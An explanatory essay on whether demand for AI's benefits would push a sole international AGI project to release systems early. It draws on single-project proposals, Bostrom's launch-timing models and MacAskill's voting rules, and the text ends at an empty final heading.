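# Demand for AI benefits as a pressure to release when a developer has no rivals

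## What pressure remains when a developer has no rivals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build most of them, in competition with one another, and the United States and China both treat leadership in frontier AI as a matter of national power. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Some researchers fear that competition leads developers to neglect safety, and they have proposed giving the work to a single project that alone would have the permission or the means to build frontier AI. Its member states would fund and govern it jointly, and it could work more slowly because it would have no rivals.

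*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, suggests that under a worldwide cap on computing power, the world's only AGI project could do its research "without getting locked into a dangerous race to godlike AI". Whether it could depends on why developers hurry. One reason is race pressure, the fear that another developer or state will get there first, and a true monopoly would end it. But people and governments also want what the systems can do, such as finding medicines or raising growth, and they would want it just as much from a sole supplier. This demand pressure could therefore continue after the last competitor is gone.

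### Building, using and releasing

A developer can go slowly when training a system, using it internally, or releasing it. Training is a very large computation that sets the system's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The developer can then use the system internally, for its own research or for the governments that own the developer. Release means letting people outside the project use the system. A general release opens it to everyone, while restricted access opens it to chosen users, usually through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

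Training and deployment can require separate approvals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a regime in which regulators might first approve a planned training run and later, at a "release gate", decide on deployment after independent tests. They could therefore allow a system to be trained but refuse to let it be deployed.

The two pressures also push for different things. A government that fears a foreign rival wants the system built and working for its own agencies, whether or not the public can use it. Citizens and firms gain little from a system they can't use, so they care about the foregone benefits, the gains they would have had from an earlier release.

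### What the single-project plans promise

The strictest monopoly proposed is the Multinational AGI Consortium. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one highly secure facility and a global moratorium on advanced AI work elsewhere. They suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run). By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took twenty times as much. The consortium's mandate would be to build as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones, make them provably safe, and stop if it could not.

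Signatories would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific breakthroughs from narrow systems first, mentioning a cure for cancer, and general-purpose systems later. Because a cure can be distributed without releasing the system that found it, these early breakthroughs could meet some of the demand without any release. But the plan also relies on them to bring states into the treaty, and a state that joined for a cancer drug would have good reason to ask when it will arrive. The proposal does not address political feasibility.

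People use "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, to mean quite different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could steer AI through the chips it needs, lists a shared computing centre, a project to train frontier models, one for public goods such as clean energy, and one for safety research. A joint project of this kind could halt temporarily if a member state raised serious concerns about the next phase. It might offer customers in member countries an API, or let licensed bodies in each country hold the model's weights. It could publish the model openly once better ones had overtaken it.

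The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also uses the name "CERN for AI", but the institution it proposes would not be a monopoly. *Building CERN for AI*, from 2025, describes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Speed is a large part of its purpose, as it is meant to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one". It would open-source its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and run the most dangerous only on its own machines.

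William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, takes a different model, Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Under the philosopher's plan, a US-led coalition of democracies would hold at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. His definition of AGI is stricter than the one above because the system must also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Outsiders would need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than the one for MAGIC. The monopoly is meant to provide breathing space, and MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

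But MacAskill's project would bring AGI closer, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He would gladly accept an earlier date in exchange for the power to stop and start development. Access would be fairly broad. Countries that refrain from frontier training would get cheap restricted API access and a share of the equity, though deployment would need a supermajority of votes. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that such a project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the automation of AI research. Companies could then keep selling many other AI capabilities, which the public could use while it waited.

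Benefit sharing means giving countries access to AI, its products or its revenue. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a body with this as its whole purpose, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would bring advanced systems to societies that commercial developers serve badly. The paper acknowledges that a general-purpose system is hard to spread without also spreading its dangerous uses. Even with no rivals, the Collaborative would count a long delay as a failure to do its job.

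### A small model of the release decision

Suppose a project has a working system and must choose between releasing it now and releasing it in a month. Releasing now brings people a month of benefits that they would otherwise have missed. Call that B. If a rival would have moved first, releasing now also avoids the loss from being overtaken, R. Against these stands S, the harm that one more month of testing and repair would have prevented. The project releases when

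B + R > S

Removing the rivals sets R to zero, and the condition becomes B > S.

Suppose B = 3 and R = 5, which are invented numbers in arbitrary units. At S = 6, the project releases if it has rivals, because B + R = 8 exceeds 6, and waits if it has none, because 3 does not. This is the case that advocates of a single project have in mind. At S = 2 the project releases with or without rivals, and at S = 9 it waits with or without them, so removing the competition makes no difference. A monopoly therefore changes the decision only when S is between 3 and 8, and it does not guarantee that S will be in that range.

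S should also shrink over time if testers find the worst faults first. If it starts at 12 and drops by one each month, a project with rivals releases in month 5, when S has reached 7. Without rivals, it releases in month 10, when S has reached 2, so removing rivals delays release by five months. If B then rises from 3 to 7, perhaps because the system turns out to be good at discovering drugs, the monopolist releases in month 6, and the delay shrinks from five months to one.

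The model is slightly too simple, because B and S both rise when a developer has no rivals. B rises because people have no substitute when a monopolist delays. When rivals exist, people can often use another developer's system, so they lose little from a month's delay by one developer. S rises because nobody else will release the same hazard during the monopolist's delay. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

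Formal work on AI races mostly concerns rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains) or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two states are nearly level and each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than it fears catastrophe, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both do better to pause.

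Each state in that model ends with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. Having the system a month sooner is valuable only for the lead it gives. That is a fair simplification for studying an arms race, but it leaves B out, so a proof that two states would rationally stop racing doesn't show that their citizens would be content to wait.

### Whether a monopolist would bother to sell

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that a single Western AGI project would give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argue that competition gives companies a very strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and that a single project would not naturally have that reason. They are thinking of future systems that people could use to reshape their own lives, and they fear a wide gap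 in power between the project and everyone else. Their best guess is that centralising Western development would be net bad, though they call this very uncertain.

In the model, B is a benefit to the public, and it affects a project's decision only as far as somebody presses the project to take it into account. If only a third of the benefit counts, B = 3 is weighed as 1, and at S = 2 the monopolist now waits, where before it released. The disagreement is over whether ministers, budgets and voters put this pressure on a public project nearly as well as customers' money does in a market.

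Some of the commercial incentive could also remain. MacAskill's member states would own equity and take a share of the profits, and CFG expects that selling direct access to the most advanced models could bring in more than its programmes cost. Owners earn nothing from an unused system, but a monopolist can earn a great deal by selling to a few customers at a high price, so profit is a stronger reason to release a system early than to release it widely.

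Hadshar and Davidson consider restoring some competition by having many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. They doubt this would last, because it would depend on policy rather than competitive survival, and policy is easier to reverse. This is a good point, but it applies equally to caution, because a decision to hold a system back is also a policy that the next government can drop.

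Their prediction about access could also come true even if pressure for speed is strong. They expect a single project to work more closely with the US government than any one of several projects would. Such a project might use a new system inside government at once but release it to the public late or never, which would leave the public with more to ask for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the economy loses growth if centralised development does not come with a widespread ability to build on the systems and deploy them.

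### Which rivals are gone

A developer can have three kinds of rival: market competitors, which sell comparable systems to its customers; state competitors, which are governments building or backing such a system; and potential entrants, which could start building one. The proposals differ a good deal on which of these would be absent.

| Project | Market competitor | State competitor | Potential entrant |
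|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | None above the compute limit | States that stay outside the treaty | Anyone able to evade the limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | None for AGI among members | China, unless it joins | Other states acting together |
| Single Western project | None in the West | China | Other states |
| CFG's European CERN for AI | American and Chinese firms | United States and China | Many |

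Most of the available evidence on public monopolies comes from cases where only market competition was absent. If a public body has a strong rival abroad, its haste may be a response to that rival, so it shows little about pressure from demand.

Real plans also tend to remove market competitors before dealing with adversaries. Belfield's US-led partnership would begin with a pilot, fold in the remaining projects in its fourth phase, and seek agreements with adversaries only in its fifth. Hadshar and Davidson add that a merger of Western projects could prompt China to centralise and speed up. If the projects merged partly to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could become politically harder. Teams within the merged project might also race one another.

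Potential entrants are the hardest to rule out. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) urge mid-sized economies with substantial AI capacity, which they call "bridge powers", to pool their chips, researchers and data and build their own frontier models. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. MacAskill lists the threat of such a programme among the ways other states can put pressure on Washington.

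Entry gets easier over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A fixed cap on training runs therefore becomes less effective, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that they would have to lower theirs. Holding back also gives outsiders a reason to enter. The bridge powers' case for building their own models rests largely on the fear that frontier states will restrict access or withhold their best systems. If a monopolist holds back for longer than its customers will accept, their demand for AI's benefits may bring back pressure from rivals.

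## What delay costs, and who bears the cost

The release rule above used invented numbers for B, the benefit people miss when a project waits. For a system able to transform medicine, much of that benefit would be lives saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks superintelligence could save a great many of them, and asks how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth taking to get it sooner.

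His models have no rival developers and a single planner picks the date, so they show roughly what a monopolist would do if it cared only about people now alive. He calls this standpoint person-affecting. An impersonal standpoint would also count all possible future generations, but he leaves that analysis for other work. The narrower standpoint has some merit for a study of political pressure, since future generations can't vote or lobby.

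### A threshold of 97%

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. By "launch" he means deployment at scale, which is close to general release as used here. He supposes that without superintelligence people have 40 more years to live on average, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, and a person who always faced that rate would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

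The launch either works or kills everyone, the latter with probability x. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. That is a startling figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The alternative in this comparison is a world that never gets superintelligence. A project that already has a system, and is wondering whether to test it for another year, faces a different choice.

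### How long waiting pays

The timing model deals with that choice. Safety work lowers the risk while the planner waits, but people go on dying. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate k, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−kt). If the launch comes at time t, a person can expect

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−kt))/m1

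years of life. The first term is the time people live through while waiting. The second is the share still alive at launch, times the chance that the launch works, times 1,400.

Now suppose the risk has come down to P, and the planner considers waiting slightly longer. This reduces the risk at a rate of kP. It also costs m0(1 − P), because the people who die in the meantime would have had a 1 − P chance of a very long life. A small credit, m1, comes off that cost for the time people live through before launch. The gain and the cost are equal when

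P = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

and below that level of risk, waiting no longer pays. This is the earlier rule, B > S, with lives as the unit: kP is the harm that more safety work would prevent, and the deaths during the wait are the foregone benefit.

Take a starting risk of 20%, and let safety work halve the risk every year. Then k is 0.693 and the stopping level is 0.0243 ÷ 0.718, or 3.4%. Getting from 20% down to 3.4% takes 2.6 years. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, k is 0.105, the stopping level is 18.6%, and the planner reaches it in about 0.7 years. The table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same answers, 2.6 years and 8.1 months. (One cell of that table looks like a slip. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year it has 14.3 years, where the formula gives about 31.)

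Slower safety progress leads to a shorter wait because, at a risk of 20%, a year of waiting does as much harm as adding about 1.9 percentage points of risk, however well the safety work is going. If the risk halves every year, it initially falls at a rate of 13.9 points a year, so waiting is well worthwhile. If it falls by 10% a year, the initial rate is 2.1 points, barely enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. At 1% a year, the rate is 0.2 points, so the planner launches immediately and accepts the full 20%. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.3 years.

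In this model, a lack of rivals is not enough to justify a long delay. Waiting must also improve safety fast enough, so a project whose safety research is going badly has less reason to wait. In the 10% case, the planner would launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

A constant death rate of 1/40 a year means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of some 8 billion people. Both rates can be right, because most people have decades left and death rates rise with age. But the stopping rule depends on how many people die during the wait. Using 0.8% instead of 1/40 lengthens the first wait from 2.6 years to about four, and the second from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for the ageing of today's population. Assuming a constant rate therefore favours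 earlier release, and heavily so in the second case.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Decision-makers often give less weight to benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The 97% threshold then drops to about 44%. Discounting therefore weakens the case for haste, because the planner would be risking near-term years to gain mostly distant ones.

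Bostrom then adds the assumptions that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now and that people are cautious about gambling with their lifespan. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He represents this caution with a standard measure of risk aversion from health economics, set at a fairly mild value. A person with that degree of caution would take the flip if heads multiplied their remaining years by a little over 2.5.

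| Assumptions, from a 20% starting risk | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 2.6 years | 8.1 months |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 1.9 years | Launch at once |
| And risk aversion | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |

In the 50% column, where safety work goes well, the planner waits two or three years under any of these assumptions. In the 10% column, the wait ranges from zero to 2.6 years, and even the cautious planner launches at a risk of 17.9%.

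Impatience can also lead a planner to launch sooner. If life would be much better after launch, a planner with a high discount rate doesn't want to wait years for the improvement. This is probably closer to the impatience of a government that wants growth before the next election.

### Why the pause comes late

In these versions the risk falls at a steady rate, whether or not the dangerous system exists yet. Bostrom instead expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterward, they can study AGI directly, run it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work.

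In one of his schedules, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If a system starts with a 20% risk, the risk falls to about 14% after 0.3 years and about 10% after 1.3 years. The planner launches then, just as the rate of decline drops to 5% a year. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

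If AGI is five years away, the planner can bring it forward, and the starting risk is 20%, the best course is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MacAskill's plan for an international project has a similar structure.

The rates in this schedule are assumptions, and the short late pause follows fairly directly from them. But if they are even roughly right, a month of delay adds the most safety once a working system exists and people cannot use it, which is also when demand pressure is strongest.

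In a further version, the planner learns about the risk by testing. A system with a true risk of 20% has a 20% chance of failing each test, so testing can identify very risky systems but is little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. The planner then does best to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom points out that testing has this value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

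### Who gains from an early launch

All these waiting times are averages over people whose interests differ. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. Under the stopping rule, someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch in about eight months, while someone with sixty years left would do best to wait just over three years. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, the best choice is an immediate launch for the first person and a four-year wait for the second.

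The gap is even wider at the extremes. In the model, the launch would give everyone the death rate that healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have. A year's delay barely lowers these young people's chance of surviving to the launch, so on life expectancy alone they should want the project to wait until the risk is very low. Someone with terminal cancer has almost nothing to lose from an early launch and may have no other hope.

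Sickness and poverty also matter because people whose lives are already hard lose less if a launch goes wrong. The poor tend to die sooner, and life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life, but Bostrom finds that a gap remains. He adds that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, should launch earlier than one who weighs everyone equally.

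One version of that view has the opposite effect, because it gives the stronger claim to the young, who also have the most to lose from a botched launch. Some people feel that a life of about seventy years is complete, so dying at thirty is a tragedy but dying at ninety is not. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes mainly from the frailty and loneliness that often go with old age, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

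Family ties might blur the division between old and young. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these two effects roughly cancel out.

The poor and the old would gain from an earlier launch only if the benefits reached them. In the model, death rates drop for everyone on the day of the launch. If the treatments took ten years to reach people, about 22% of those alive at launch would die before getting them. This lag would hardly change the best launch date, because each year's delay would still push everyone's treatment back by a year, but it would matter a great deal to an 80-year-old. If treatments reached rich countries first, people in poor countries would face the full risk on launch day and get their share of the benefits later. An early launch is therefore much better for them if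 the project has a working system for sharing the benefits.

### Growth instead of longer lives

Many of the benefits would be income and goods. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones examines how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 1% a year, the total risk reaches 33% over forty years. Jones finds that the best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

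A small example shows why, though the numbers are not his. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of well-being. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (so a year at c times today's income is worth 5 + ln c), people would accept a 32% risk of extinction in return for ten times their present income, and a 58% risk for a thousand times. If well-being instead levels off as income rises (5 + 1 − 1/c), they would accept a 15% risk for ten times their income and only 17% for a thousand times. In the second case, more income adds little to well-being once people are comfortable, so they would accept little extra risk to get it.

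Jones finds that the planner will tolerate a much higher total risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, but extra years of healthy life don't lose value in this way. So in a rich society, the prospect of cures is a better argument for early release than the prospect of higher incomes. In a poor country, higher incomes could matter almost as much.

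Delay also costs output, and the amount depends on how much AI would raise growth. Suppose AI would raise output by an extra 0.1% a year for ten years, on a cautious view, or 1.5% a year, on an optimistic one, and that output would then stay on the higher path. A one-year delay would leave output one annual step below that path in each of the ten years, after which it would catch up. The ten gaps add up to one year of the final gain, which is 1% of a year's output on the cautious view and 16% on the optimistic one. For every $100 trillion of annual world output, the loss is $1 trillion or $16 trillion.

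Most of that loss comes late or in small amounts. In the first year the economy would be 0.1% smaller than it could have been, or 1.5% smaller on the optimistic view. If the faster growth never ended, however, the economy would never catch up, and the gap on the optimistic view would stay at about 1.5%.

These sums apply only if the project withholds everything for the whole year. Bostrom uses a single launch date for simplicity and expects the real process to be more gradual. A project could give restricted access to hospitals or laboratories and widen it step by step. People would then get part of the benefit early, and the project would learn from the system's use. This protects well against harms that show up early and that the project can reverse, but much less against a system that behaves well in limited use and causes a catastrophe later.

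### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper for leaving out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of people who might live in the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that protecting that future should be a leading moral priority. In 2003 he showed that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Häggström regards the restriction to existing people as a deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion when critics challenge it.

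Even a little concern for future generations can delay the launch considerably. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the planner in the basic model launches after about nine years, when the risk is still 32% and people can expect 774 more years of life. If the same people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might live after them, they could wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%. The extra thirteen years reduce life expectancy by only a tenth because it changes slowly around its peak.

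In a reply under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that nobody can take the waiting times as advice, and the paper explicitly disclaims support for any particular policy. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and we are lucky that they did not.

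Häggström also objects that the analysis measures well-being and ignores what people want. He suspects that if the average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and refuse even 1%. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but if Häggström is right about public attitudes, an elected government that followed Bostrom's model would be acting against its voters' wishes.

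A third objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each passes the test, because the average is 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Most people would call that launch an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to Bostrom's original gamble, which risks extinction, because it would leave survivors who could rebuild. The same argument applies to whatever risk remains at launch in the more elaborate models.

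He answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and that an extra century of life may be worth less to someone who already has ten. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. A lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons not to treat the two cases as equivalent, but they don't justify using the 97% figure to guide policy, and they make the original gamble look worse.

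### What people would notice

A delay can do people great harm without creating much pressure to release. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests as he measures them. They may disagree with him about how dangerous AGI is or how good life after it would be. They may care about relatives or later generations, misjudge their own interests, or avoid saying what they want because it sounds selfish. A healthy man of 75 is, by Bostrom's measure, one of the people with the most to gain from an early launch, but he may not believe that it would give him 1,400 years of life.

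Voters may overlook part of the risk as well. Bostrom has defended his approach by arguing that governments and voters give little weight to people not yet conceived, and not much to living people in other countries. Critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both points are fair, though governments spend far more on the present population than on its distant descendants. B and S, as voters and governments weigh them, are therefore both smaller than their true values, and it is hard to say in general which shrinks more.

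A government that counts only its own citizens faces much the same trade-off between delay and catastrophe as one that counts everyone. A country with 1% of the world's people would suffer about 1% of the deaths from delay and about 1% of the deaths in a global catastrophe. The trade-off does vary with the age, health and income of a country's population. Other things being equal, an ageing member state such as Japan should want an earlier release than a country with a young and healthy population. A government that plans only as far as the next budget might ignore longevity and consider only the growth that release could bring this year.

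Bostrom also describes how a project could wait too long. Decision-makers could keep postponing a launch, like someone who has resolved to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Even if each decision-maker is perfectly consistent, the people in charge at any given time may be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this. A single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing, might keep delaying indefinitely, and then pressure from the people who are dying in the meantime would improve its decisions.

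## How member governments press for release

If an international body kept postponing a launch, as Bostrom fears, its member governments could press for release because they write its mandate, vote on its decisions and fund its work. They could also insist on the access promised in the treaty, or threaten to leave and build their own system. Their leverage would depend on the treaty's terms. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, is concrete enough to use as an example.

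### The mandate

The founding governments have the most influence before the project exists, because each can refuse to sign until the text suits it. The text they agree on becomes the standard for later arguments about release. MacAskill's draft treaty describes a project to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". In it, "safe" requires extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control, and "beneficial" includes helping people live longer, happier and more flourishing lives.

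A health minister who wanted a release could cite the draft's definition of "beneficial", and a cautious colleague could respond with its definition of "safe". The draft doesn't rank one above the other or set a deadline for the benefits. A mandate with a growth target or a deadline would give governments a much stronger case for release.

The draft sets one deadline, for replacing the treaty itself. Members must replace the interim arrangement with a definitive one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If the project built AGI and held it back, its members would be renegotiating the treaty during those years, and any government with a say in the new terms could demand a release in return for its agreement.

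### Who can block a release

In MacAskill's proposal, deploying a system requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, so six of the nine must agree.

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", which stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

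It is less clear which of these shares carry votes. Companies get no votes, and non-member countries probably get none either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table is based on the assumption that shares without a vote don't count toward the total.

| Who votes | Total votes | Two-thirds | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and countries in good standing; countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
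| Members only; countries buy the whole 23% | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Founders only; companies buy the whole 23%, or nobody has bought any yet | 67 | 44.7 | None |

If there are 100 votes in total, the United States and all the other founders together have 67, which is only just enough to pass this part of the test. If there are only 67, the United States has more than three-quarters of them and passes alone. If countries in good standing can't vote, it passes alone as long as other countries have bought no more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. This would probably be the case in the early years, before the project has sold much equity.

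The votes alone would therefore do little to restrain the United States, and the count of founders matters more. The United States can block any release, because it always has more than a third of the votes. Any four of the eight other founders can also block one, though they would own only 7.5% of the project if the eight divided their 15% equally. Without the founders' test, all eight could not block a release, because their 15 votes are less than a third of any total in the table.

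A government that wants a release must therefore bargain for the support of Washington and enough other founders to make six. Washington is best placed to bargain, since half of the project's computing power would be on its territory and it could offer other founders a larger share of what the system produces.

The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. This may be a slip in a work-in-progress note, but it would let the United States release a system against the wishes of every other founder if companies held enough of the equity. The founders would still have a physical safeguard if MacAskill's proposal to split the encrypted model weights among them proved feasible, since nobody could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed.

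### Taking a system back

Testers might find a serious fault in a system after the project releases it. The proposal counts "deployment decisions" as major ones, which might include a decision to withdraw the system. The draft treaty uses the narrower phrase "when to deploy a model" and does not mention withdrawal.

If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, it needs only a simple majority of votes. The United States could then withdraw a system on its own, and the other members could not withdraw one without its support.

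If withdrawal needs the same majority as release, the rule favours the status quo. Five founders, including the United States, might think a system is too dangerous to use, while the other four want it for their hospitals and tax offices. The four can't gather the six founders needed to release it, so it stays in the laboratory. But if the system is already in use when this split arises, it stays in use, because the five can't gather six founders to withdraw it.

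Governments that press for release would then need to succeed only once, because a later majority of founders could not reverse the decision. A few months of enthusiasm, or a change of government in one or two countries, could be enough. Cautious members who foresaw this might reject a release they would have accepted as a trial, so the rule could also delay some releases.

The plan would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, as a defence against an American takeover. This cruder method could stop a system that customers reach through an API, but it would be useless once the project had published the weights, because anyone could keep a copy.

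### Money, promised access and the threat to leave

The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project paid for one such run and countries in good standing got their combined 10% stake free, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders about $21 billion each on average, and later buyers $256 billion in total. At an interest rate of 5%, each year without revenue would cost the investors $50 billion, which would appear in a budget, unlike the lost value of an undiscovered medicine.

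Finance ministers could also refuse to pay for the next training run until the last one had brought in revenue. MacAskill's project would sell its equity in stages to finance successive runs, so it would have to keep finding willing buyers. But the members have already paid for the finished system, so a smaller budget would mainly slow work on its successor, which the most cautious among them might welcome. The threat would have more effect on the project's managers and contractors, who want to keep building.

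Countries outside the project have no such budget to withhold, but if they never received the API access the plan promises, they could complain and start training frontier models again. The draft treaty protects the project against this complaint, at least on paper, because it promises access only to models the project has chosen to open and sets no date for opening any. That wording would probably not persuade a government that had closed its own programme and received nothing for three years.

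Some countries could make threats as well as complaints. MacAskill lists several that would make the US government more willing to share control in the first place. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold processors or lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), or sell them to China instead. Others could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after Europe's joint aircraft maker.

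Member governments could later use the same threats to demand a release. The Netherlands might own only 2% of the project, but the most advanced lithography machines come from a Dutch company, so its government has far more power over the next training run than over the vote. A threat to build a rival would also bring back race pressure.

MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was near. Leaving would also be expensive, because countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Countries with larger markets and chip industries of their own could better bear that loss, so a threat to leave is most credible from the governments that need the project least.

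### What governments say they want

Governments have already told voters to expect a great deal from AI. When the British government accepted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. This could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. The plan urges public services to try AI tools quickly and spread the ones that work.

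President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy, which runs it, wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. If a sole developer delayed release by a year, a tenth of that time would be gone, and officials would have to explain the shortfall.

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, urges the United States to meet foreign demand for AI by exporting its hardware, models and software to friendly countries. It warns that those countries will otherwise turn to America's rivals. If no rival could supply them, they would have to ask Washington again or build their own AI.

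Developing countries ask for access to AI more often than for faster releases. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance that meets the needs of the Global South and for wider access to the technology. A country that can hardly afford today's systems may gain more from cheap access to them than from an earlier release of the next ones. A project could therefore meet some of these demands by sharing older systems while it keeps testing the newest.

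Trump has been the bluntest about pace. On 26 September 2026, as heads of AI companies were urging caution, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Competition with China may explain much of this. Still, a president who had promised voters fast progress might find it awkward to vote for a long delay even after the rivalry ended.

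### The dispute over Fable and Mythos

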